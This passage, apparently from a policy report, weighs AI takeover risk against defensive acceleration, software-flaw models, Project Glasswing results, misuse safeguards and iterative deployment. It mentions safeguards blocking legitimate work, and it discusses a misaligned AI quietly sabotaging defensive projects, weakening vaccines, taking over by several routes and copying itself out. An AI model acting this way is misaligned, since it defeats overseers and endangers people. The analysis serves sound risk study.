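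He also thinks that even a six-month lead would probably be too much for a defender to overcome. Buterin explained this kind of worry in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader's ability and the others' stays the same, but if progress accelerates, the ratio grows. If some measure of ability doubles every six months, a company six months behind has half the leader's ability. If the doubling time falls to one month, a six-month gap makes the leader 64 times as capable. Buterin said the worst case was a single breakthrough that let its discoverer find all the other improvements first and take over.

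Tom Davidson, who studies AI risk, replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month gap might matter less, because the leading AI would still need years to build enough physical infrastructure. Kokotajlo also objected that a country could survive the first strike and still lose. Even if France protected its power grid from hacking, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

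Several commenters argued that a superhuman AI would get round any fixed set of defences. Abram Demski wrote that its method of killing people would probably be better than any plan humans could imagine, so showing that bioweapons might fail proves little. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* makes a similar point with a scene from the television series *Black Mirror* in which swarms of artificial bees break windows and squeeze through cracks in doors to kill people. Within a few years, AI systems might invent technologies that would otherwise have arrived in 2050, and defenders might have no protection against them.

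Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that society would prepare even if it could. He pointed out that COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic.

Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about whether an AI could get away with sabotage. Davidson suggested that a company ask both its AI and human experts to list the 50 best defensive projects. If the AI missed an obviously good idea, the company would have some evidence that it was misaligned. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could fund impressive projects while quietly neglecting the few that threatened its plans, and that a handful of suspicious employees could not convince everyone else. When another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, described a company whose whole staff wanted better defences, Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if the staff also distrusted their AI.

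Kokotajlo accepts several of Buterin's points. He thinks a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, and that slower AI progress would leave more time to build defences. Simple defences built early are also harder to sabotage. A misaligned AI could secretly weaken a vaccine it designed in 2029, but would find it much harder to ruin millions of respirators that people had tested and stored years before. It could still look for an attack that respirators don't stop.

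### When resilience would still help

Resilience could reduce the risk of total failure if a takeover needed physical resources that people could keep from the AI. How much it would help depends on whether the AI needs several things at once or has several alternatives. Suppose an AI needs money, factories, weapons, chips and political support, and has an independent 50% chance of getting each. Its chance of success is about 3%, and blocking any one of the five reduces it to zero. But if the AI has five independent ways to take over, each with a 50% chance of working, its chance of success is about 97%. Blocking one lowers it only to 94%, and blocking four still leaves a 50% chance. Buterin's critics think the second case is more realistic.

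Resilience could also help by slowing a takeover, if people could still use the extra time to correct the AI or shut it down. In a pandemic, respirators give scientists time to make a vaccine, and the virus does nothing deliberate to stop them. A misaligned AI would also use the time, perhaps to build factories or win over officials. A month's delay would therefore help most if the authorities already know the AI is dangerous and have an off switch ready. If they spend the month arguing about whether anything is wrong, the delay may help the AI more.

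Even if recovery from a takeover is impossible, resilience could reduce the risk of total failure if such failure develops from disasters that society could have survived, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative account. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the congestion prevented them from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. *Extinction of the human species* argues more generally that a civilisation that handles lesser catastrophes well will have more resources and better coordination when it faces a threat of extinction.

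A pandemic could make an AI takeover more likely in the same way. In the Sable story, people hand more power to AI because they need its help against a pandemic, and better biodefence would give them less reason to do so. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a fifth of the 10% chance of an AI catastrophe comes from situations like this, and that resilience halves that part. The chance of a catastrophe then falls to 9%. If people fail to contain half of all AI catastrophes and never recover from those, the chance of extinction falls from 5% to 4.5%.

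## Defensive technology and the balance between attack and defence

Defensive acceleration, often written d/acc, is the strategy of speeding up technologies that protect more than they endanger, such as respirators, air filters and secure software. Vitalik Buterin introduced the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and developed it in *d/acc* (2025).

He divides defence into four fields. Biological defence includes wastewater monitoring, better indoor air and vaccines whose designs anyone can check. In cyber defence he favours formal verification (proving mathematically that software does what its designers specified) and sandboxing (confining a program so it can't damage the rest of the computer). Information defence helps people judge what they read, for example through Community Notes, which let social media users add context to misleading posts. Physical defence includes solar panels and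 batteries, which can keep a house running when the grid fails.

Buterin wants these tools to work without a trusted authority in charge, partly because authorities make mistakes. His example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air. The strategy assumes that neither attackers nor defenders have a permanent advantage, so people can shift the balance by choosing which technologies to build.

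Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technology seldom shifts the balance between attack and defence much. If he is right, AI is less likely to make attacks easier, but accelerating defensive technology would also help less. The debate over his claim centres on a long-run graph of death rates in conflict, which shows no clear trend. Cullen O'Keefe replies in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. For instance, attacks could become easier while deaths stayed flat if countries spent more on protecting themselves. O'Keefe does accept that the lack of a trend hints at some kind of stability.

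### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

The offence-defence balance is roughly how easy attacking is compared with defending. Some scholars define it as a ratio of spending. If a country needs $3 million of forces to beat a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, object that this definition treats the ratio as the same at every level of spending. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can walk round it, so extending it along the whole border far more than doubles its value.

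Their definition allows the balance to change. Let A be what the attacker invests, D what the defender invests, and F(A, D) the success that the attacker can expect. For any chosen level of success, S:

balance = D ÷ (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S)

A larger number means that attacking is easier. This ratio is the inverse of the older one, so the country that needs $3 million to beat $1 million of defence has a balance of one third.

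Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to software flaws. They are interested in zero days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program contains N flaws, and each side finds a random selection of them, one for each unit of effort. Until one side has found them all, the number of zero days the attacker can expect is:

zero days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

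| Flaws each side finds | Zero days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more to use. Later, the defender has found so many that the attacker rarely finds a new one. The balance shifts in the same way, first towards the attacker and then towards the defender. When the defender has found 50 flaws, an attacker who wants one zero day needs to find only two, which gives a balance of 25 (50 divided by 2). When the defender has found 90, the attacker needs to find ten, and the balance falls to 9.

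AI that makes it easier to search for software flaws has the same effect as both sides searching harder, so it could help attackers at first and defenders eventually. The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the model predicts.

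The model also assumes a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it, but in practice someone has to fix it first. Suppose defenders fix only a quarter of the flaws they find. If each side finds 10 of the 100 flaws, the attacker has about 10 usable ones. If each side finds 50, the attacker has about 44, and if each side finds all 100, the attacker has 75. In this version, extra searching by both sides starts to favour defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find.

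### What early access gave defenders in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early use of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company said AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The project's partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, were to repair important software before attackers obtained similar models.

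The software model shows why a head start is valuable for the defender. Suppose each side finds 10 of 100 flaws, so the attacker has nine zero days, or flaws the defender hasn't found. If both sides then get a tool that finds 60 flaws, the attacker's total rises to 24. If only the defender gets the tool, the attacker's total falls to four.

By Anthropic's account, finding flaws went very well. Its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. By October, Anthropic was claiming at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

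Repairs went more slowly, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in this software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the first totals for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives later ones.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
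| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The patched share is far below the half that the software model requires, but it was measured at one point in time, when maintainers had received some of the reports only days before. Some maintainers may also have fixed flaws without announcing it.

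Anthropic says that finding flaws used to be the slow part of security work, and that the slow part is now checking, reporting and repairing them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports. Businesses repairing their own code moved much faster, using a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support towards fixing flaws and getting the patched software to users.

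Outsiders have questioned the numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' ratings in Anthropic's public ledger. Among flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. He also found that the ledger and the dashboard gave different counts of the flaws maintainers had fixed. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) still found a gap, with 217 fixes in the ledger and 629 on the dashboard. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports weren't vulnerabilities. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check the ledger.

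In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers using those other models may already have similar abilities, and the defenders' head start is smaller than it looks. Two outside results support Anthropic's view that Mythos was a real advance, although neither compares how well models find unknown flaws in large amounts of code. The security company XBOW called it a significant step up on a test of attacks on websites. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which simulate attacks that take many steps.

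A cyber range measures how well a model attacks, and defenders often need that skill too, because companies test their networks by trying to break into them. Anthropic now sorts vetted security teams into three levels of access. The Hacker News describes a test of 50 attack tasks in which safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for teams with the basic level of access. The safeguards blocked none for teams cleared to carry out test attacks, and the model completed 34 tasks for them, the same number as with no safeguards. Protection against misuse by these teams therefore depends entirely on Anthropic's judgement of whom to trust.

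### From a patch to a protected computer

A patch protects only the people who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant found at least one criminal or spying operation that can turn a new patch into a working attack without human help. Users who wait a month to update are therefore in more danger than they used to be.

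They also have far more patches to install. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft released more than 5,100 security fixes between January and mid-November 2026, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. When attackers began exploiting a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished testing them. This saves time, but AI-written patches can introduce new flaws.

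OpenSSH's developers noticed that several times, after an AI tool had found a security flaw, a different researcher found the same one independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model implies that this helps defenders, because repairing a flaw that attackers would also have found stops them from using it. It also makes delay riskier, since somebody else will probably find the flaw soon. The OpenSSH team responded by releasing fixes more often instead of saving them up.

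So far, known attacks have not increased nearly as much as discoveries of flaws. Of roughly 95,000 flaws that received a public identifier in 2026, CISA had listed only about 200 as exploited by mid-November. VulnCheck found only two exploited flaws among 442 that it traced to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the others in time. Most of these flaws may also never have been much use to attackers, in which case the totals exaggerate both the danger and the benefit of finding them. Many attacks don't need a software flaw. For example, no patch would have stopped the fake job interviews that led to the Binance theft.

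Narayanan and Kapoor use automated bug-finding tools as an example of a technology that society absorbed without restricting it. Events in 2026 give this some support, because these tools became much more powerful and the internet kept working. Older tools were a weaker test, because when Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in 2019, human testers still regularly found flaws that automated tools missed. But in 2026 Anthropic also restricted the most capable tool, keeping Mythos Preview from the public while its partners fixed flaws. Nobody knows what would have happened if criminals had had access from the first day. The restriction was voluntary and much milder than the licences and bans that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose, so the episode doesn't support those either.

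### Why biological defence is harder

Software companies can fix a flaw once and send the repair to millions of computers. Human immune systems are harder to update, and a vaccine usually protects against only one pathogen or its close relatives.

Biological attack may also be inherently cheaper than defence, because a virus copies itself. An attacker pays to make it once, while defenders may have to protect everyone. The American respirators in the Four Pillars plan, for example, might cost up to $500 million. If an attacker could build a pathogen for a hypothetical $1 million, the defender would be spending up to 500 times as much.

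But the United States can afford $500 million far more easily than most terrorists can afford $1 million. The balance shows what defence costs but doesn't determine who wins. The same respirators would also work against the next airborne pathogen, so a second attacker would pay again while the defender would pay only for replacements. The cost argument is more worrying if AI makes attacks so cheap that many people can attempt them, or if attackers choose pathogens that spread by other routes.

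Screening DNA orders is meant to make attacks harder. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If 95% of companies do this, a determined attacker can look for one of the other 5%, so screening will stop far fewer than 95% of serious attempts. It would still stop careless attackers and make others spend more time searching, which gives police a better chance of noticing them. Getting the last companies to screen could help more than all the earlier progress, but it requires every country with such companies to cooperate. Even if every company screened its orders, they would miss sequences that nobody has recognised as dangerous.

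Air cleaning and masks depend less on complete coverage. An outbreak shrinks if each infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other on average, so defenders don't need to prevent every infection. Buterin illustrates this with a fictional pandemic in 2042, after wastewater monitoring has stopped two earlier outbreaks. Widespread air filtering slows the spread, and people's pocket air testers receive a software update to recognise the new virus. The outbreak ends after 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive.

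As an invented example of how these measures combine, suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, and filtered air halves that to two. Suppose also that 60% of people follow the rules about masks and staying at home, and that this prevents 90% of the infections they would otherwise cause. The average number of people each infected person infects then falls by 54%, from 2 to 0.92, and the outbreak dies out. Without filtered air, it would fall only to 1.84, and the outbreak would keep growing.

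Garfinkel and Dafoe set out four conditions that together are enough for heavy spending to favour the defender eventually:

- The defender can make any single point safe by protecting it fully.
- With enough money, the defender can do this at every point.
- At lower levels of spending, the attacker can exploit gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

They leave attacks with pathogens for later work. For airborne diseases, respirators and clean air come fairly close to meeting the conditions if people use them. Vaccines made after an outbreak begins don't, because no amount of spending on them would protect anyone for the first few weeks or months. This is a reason to buy, before an attack, equipment that works against many pathogens, and to use early detection to limit the disease's spread until vaccines arrive.

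### If attackers win in one field

Strong defences in one field don't make up for weak defences in another. A country with excellent cybersecurity would still be in danger if anyone could start a pandemic. An AI that could choose between hacking, a plague and persuasion would probably choose whichever people had defended against least.

Where attack stays easy, Buterin expects either constant danger of catastrophe or a ruler who offers protection and then keeps power permanently. His strategy therefore needs a fallback. One option is to spend enough on defence to withstand attacks even when attackers have the advantage. Another is to restrict dangerous tools only in the field where defence has failed. For example, governments could require DNA screening and keep some biological capabilities out of public AI models, while leaving bug-finding tools widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments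 against nonproliferation would still apply, but these restrictions would affect far fewer people than a general licensing requirement for AI.

Buterin also considers what governments should do if dangerous AI may arrive within about five years, too soon to build all these defences. He first suggests making people liable for harm done with AI. He would consider including the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, as well as users and developers. If an AI broke into a hospital's neglected computers and used them to attack a power company, the hospital would owe compensation. This would give every organisation a reason to improve its security, but it would also punish organisations that were themselves victims, and small ones might not be able to pay.

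If liability weren't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would apply to every chip or none, so a government could not exempt its own army.

Buterin calls both ideas temporary because he expects laptops to match the supercomputers of about five years earlier. A pause would therefore help only if people used it to build lasting defences. Where no good defence is possible, the danger would return when the pause ended. Someone who holds the all-or-nothing view and thinks there is no good defence against superhuman AI would want a halt with no fixed end, as in MIRI's proposed treaty.

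### Defensive work that also helps attackers

A fair criticism of defensive acceleration is that some defensive work makes attackers more capable. The size of this problem depends on the technology. Cleaner air in schools gives a terrorist almost no help, but a model that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief. Some research meant to prevent pandemics makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Buterin thinks such research may have caused COVID-19, although scientists still dispute the pandemic's origin.

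Anthropic's main argument for bug-finding models is that others will soon build them anyway, so defenders should have them first. That is a good reason to share an existing model with defenders, but a weaker reason to build a more capable one, because doing so may help attackers get the same abilities sooner, through theft, imitation or a later public release. In the software model, the head start is worthwhile only if defenders finish enough repairs before attackers catch up.

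Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, so the progress that made it good at security may also have brought superhuman AI closer. This worries people who fear total failure. If they think a superhuman AI would get through better-protected networks anyway, the added protection might not seem worth the risk. Some defensive work avoids this trade-off because it doesn't require a more capable model, such as paying maintainers to fix the 4,500 reported flaws that are still unpatched.

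## Misuse safeguards and the time they buy

Maintainers need time to make repairs like these, and AI companies can give them some by keeping criminals from using the most capable models. Misuse safeguards are measures on a model, or on access to it, that stop people from using it to do harm. There are four main kinds:

- Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests.
- Classifiers are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous ones.
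- Account vetting means checking who customers are and banning those who abuse the model.
- Tiered access gives trusted customers abilities that the public can't use.

Anthropic combines these methods by offering one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, whose classifiers block most biology research and high-risk security work. An older Claude model answers the requests they block. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for direct access (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

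Safeguards also block legitimate work. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question, and a classifier that blocks it will block both of them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when the first Fable model launched in June, said the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August. Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks of all kinds than the version before it. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, but this is the company's assessment of its own product.

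Tiered access can leave out people who need protection. ORF Middle East, a think tank, objects that American companies offer their most cyber-capable models to only a few hundred approved organisations, and that nobody drawing up such a list can know who will be attacked next. Anthropic has partly dealt with this by letting its large business customers scan their own code with Mythos without going through the vetting programme, but a small clinic is unlikely to be one of those customers.

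According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government summary from December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could get past the safeguards on every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a general way past them rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. Safeguards of that strength would stop many casual criminals and slow professionals.

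### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability first appearing in leading models and becoming widely available. During this period, governments know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

The buffer ends because any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper to match. Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She therefore rejects permanent nonproliferation, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but supports short delays that give defenders time.

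If a company released a dangerous model without safeguards, criminals could use it from the first day. With safeguards, most of them would have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Developers of open-weight models can't monitor or ban people who run a downloaded copy, and users can often undo refusal training. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough upper limit on how long safeguards can delay misuse. The delay would be shorter if someone stole the closed model or found a way past its safeguards.

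The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones in general capability since January. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short security tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it only matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

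Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months from the firm Lyptus Research. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a cyber lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the gap hasn't necessarily grown since July.

The buffer may be longer after a sudden advance. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was still significantly behind the newest closed models in July. For some tasks, though, the buffer has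 already ended. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

### What a government could finish in four to seven months

Toner suggests several ways to use the buffer, including helping utilities improve their security, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. The table gives a rough judgement of what a well-run government could finish in time.

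| Threat | Probably achievable | Probably too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Order urgent patches; rehearse running hospitals without computers; send experts to the most important utilities | Replace old control systems; improve security at every school, clinic and small utility |
| Biological attacks | Buy respirators already in production; make publicly funded laboratories order DNA from companies that screen | Develop a universal flu vaccine; get every DNA company in the world to screen |

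Governments can give orders quickly, as when American agencies had three days to patch OpenSSH. Work that depends on thousands of organisations or on new science takes much longer. Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine was first authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast. The Four Pillars plan allowed about two years for respirators, clean buildings and early detection.

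Project Glasswing had been running for about seven months by November, and its backlog of unpatched open-source flaws was still growing.

A government can gain time by starting to prepare before the capability exists. Toner wants better forecasts for this reason, and she welcomes trials that test how much models help people make biological weapons. A forecast made a year ahead would extend preparation time from 4–7 months to 16–19. In 2025, she thought the warning was already clear for models that help novices make known pathogens, so governments should have begun preparing.

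The AI capabilities that defenders must guard against also keep improving. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8 during a buffer of four to seven months. Later models have exceeded this trend.

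Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated company network with no deliberately planted route in, in a test that AISI published in December. The newer model typically took about 15 hours and cost $168. The result doesn't show that AI can break into any well-defended company, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no security staff to respond, and a configuration error made the attack easier than intended. But if open-weight models stay seven months or less behind, one could do the same by the middle of 2027.

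An invented example shows why it matters how a government uses the buffer. Suppose a new capability would allow ten successful attacks a month, and defences that would stop them all take ten months to build. Safeguards stop 80% of the attacks for six months, until an equally capable open-weight model appears.

| Policy | Attacks before defences are ready |
|---|---|
| No safeguards; work on defences starts at once | 100 |
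| Safeguards; work on defences starts at once | 52 |
| Safeguards; work on defences starts after six months | 112 |

Safeguards nearly halve the number of attacks if the government starts work immediately. But if safeguards make officials complacent and work starts only when the open-weight model appears, there are more attacks than if there had been no safeguards and the government had started immediately.

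### How much harm the safeguards prevent

The value of safeguards also depends on how much a model without them would help an attacker. For biology, the best evidence is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Half could use the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025, and the other half could use only the internet. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial measured some of the help that safeguards are meant to prevent.

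Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group.

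Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (success became less likely) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished the central tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also doesn't show what an experienced biologist could do with the same models, since an expert is better at noticing wrong answers. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials secretly, so even those who succeeded didn't show they could make a weapon.

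The trial also can't show how much current models help. The models it tested often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. People have also had more practice using AI since then. The results are probably a better guide to what novices could do with the open-weight models of early 2026. On Epoch's index of general capability, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly above the 150 of GPT-5, the highest-scoring model in the trial. The index doesn't measure biology separately, so the two models may differ in that area.

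Developers think the risk from their 2026 models is higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. In September, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

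That judgement is compatible with the trial, because the trial tested different models and CB-1 concerns people with some technical background. But it is a company's assessment of its own model, and the trial shows that models can do very well on written biology tests without being much help to novices in a laboratory. A similar trial with current models would help companies decide how strict to make safeguards that also inconvenience legitimate researchers.

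The evidence for cyberattacks is more direct, because a model can carry out the whole attack on a computer. Anthropic said in June that without safeguards, people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage. In September the company kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and accepted that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless work.

### What safeguards are worth under each view

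Misuse safeguards are central on the continuum view because much of the harm its supporters expect comes from criminals and terrorists, and a company can make attacks harder for all of them by changing one product. The main disagreement is over how much to rely on the delay these safeguards create. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, but they put resilience first. Toner would use the delay to build resilience.

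On the all-or-nothing view, misuse safeguards are secondary because they control what customers do with an AI, not what the AI itself is trying to do. Checking customers' identities would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July, because the models involved were part of an internal OpenAI test. Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover, because people's experience of adapting to criminals with new tools doesn't include adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

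Safeguards could even make total failure slightly more likely. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Sales of Fable can then help pay for more capable models. Someone who expects one of those models to be fatal could count this against safeguards, although a company without safeguards might release its model anyway.

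Safeguards matter much more on the all-or-nothing view if misuse could itself cause total failure, for example if a small group used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone. A model that reached CB-2 would bring that danger closer. Even then, safeguards would only delay the danger unless people used the time to build a defence.

Security against theft is valuable on both views. A thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards, so a company that wants to prevent misuse also has to protect the model files. The same protection could keep a reckless government or company from stealing a nearly superhuman AI, and make it harder for the AI to copy itself elsewhere. To guard against self-copying, the company would also have to limit which machines the AI can reach and what it can send out, because the AI is already running on the company's computers.

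## Releasing AI systems step by step to learn from limited failures

AI companies can also release a model in steps, watch what goes wrong and use what they learn to make the next model safer. This approach, called iterative deployment, depends on bounded failures, which people can survive, notice and correct. People who hold the continuum view expect many of these failures, while those who hold the all-or-nothing view think nobody will be able to learn from the failure that matters most.

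### OpenAI's argument and its critics

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that releasing less powerful systems first would reduce "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a fuller argument two years later. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In such a "discontinuous world", developers can only practise for that moment, so they should treat today's systems with more caution than their apparent abilities warrant. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous world", developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one in use, and society has time to adapt.

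MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives one writer's opinion, not the institute's, objects that continuous progress can still be fast and dangerous. Forecasters usually call progress continuous if it follows the trend in past data. OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s. A company could predict changes of that size and still have too little time to learn from one system before building the next.

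The response also objects to using uncertainty as a reason to continue. If a system might kill everyone, its developers should wait until they can show that it won't. OpenAI hopes that more capable AI will help solve alignment, but nobody knows whether AI will be able to do that before it can cause a catastrophe.

Another dispute concerns GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 and at first withheld because people might misuse it. OpenAI's 2025 statement attributes this caution to its old belief in a discontinuous world. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, who worked there at the time, disagrees. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports his view that the release was already iterative, because OpenAI released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one. He says none of the caution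 depended on expecting a sudden leap. He worries that the new account puts the burden of proof on people who raise concerns, so that a company would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also defends the caution over GPT-2. The fears look silly now, but a gradual release is meant to show whether a model is dangerous while its developer can still switch it off. He supports iterative deployment for current models, provided companies use it partly to work out when to stop.

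### An older argument about trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky discussed the same choice for other technologies in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) with resilience (coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them). He thought modern societies relied too much on anticipation. If people must prove that something new is safe before trying it, they lose the discoveries that would have made them safer. In his view, trial and error accepts small dangers to avoid large ones.

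Wildavsky did not recommend it for everything. He thought anticipation made sense when people could predict a danger and knew what to do about it, and that resilience was usually better when they couldn't. He also discussed an objection by the philosopher Robert Goodin, who argued in writing about nuclear power that trial and error is suitable only if there is good reason to expect small errors, and if people can recognise and correct them quickly.

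For superhuman AI, these two tests give different results. Wildavsky's test favours resilience, because people can't predict how such a system would fail and don't know how to prevent those failures. But Goodin's test rules out trial and error, because an error might be neither small nor correctable.

### What learning from a failure requires

For a failure to make the next AI system safer, five things have to be true:

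1. The failure is bounded, so people are still able to respond.
2. Somebody notices it and tells the people who can act.
3. Investigators explain correctly why it happened.
4. Developers can fix the cause, and do.
5. The next system is similar enough for the lesson to apply.

The last condition is the most disputed. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would always differ so little. OpenAI partly agrees. In its 2025 statement, it calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for future ones.

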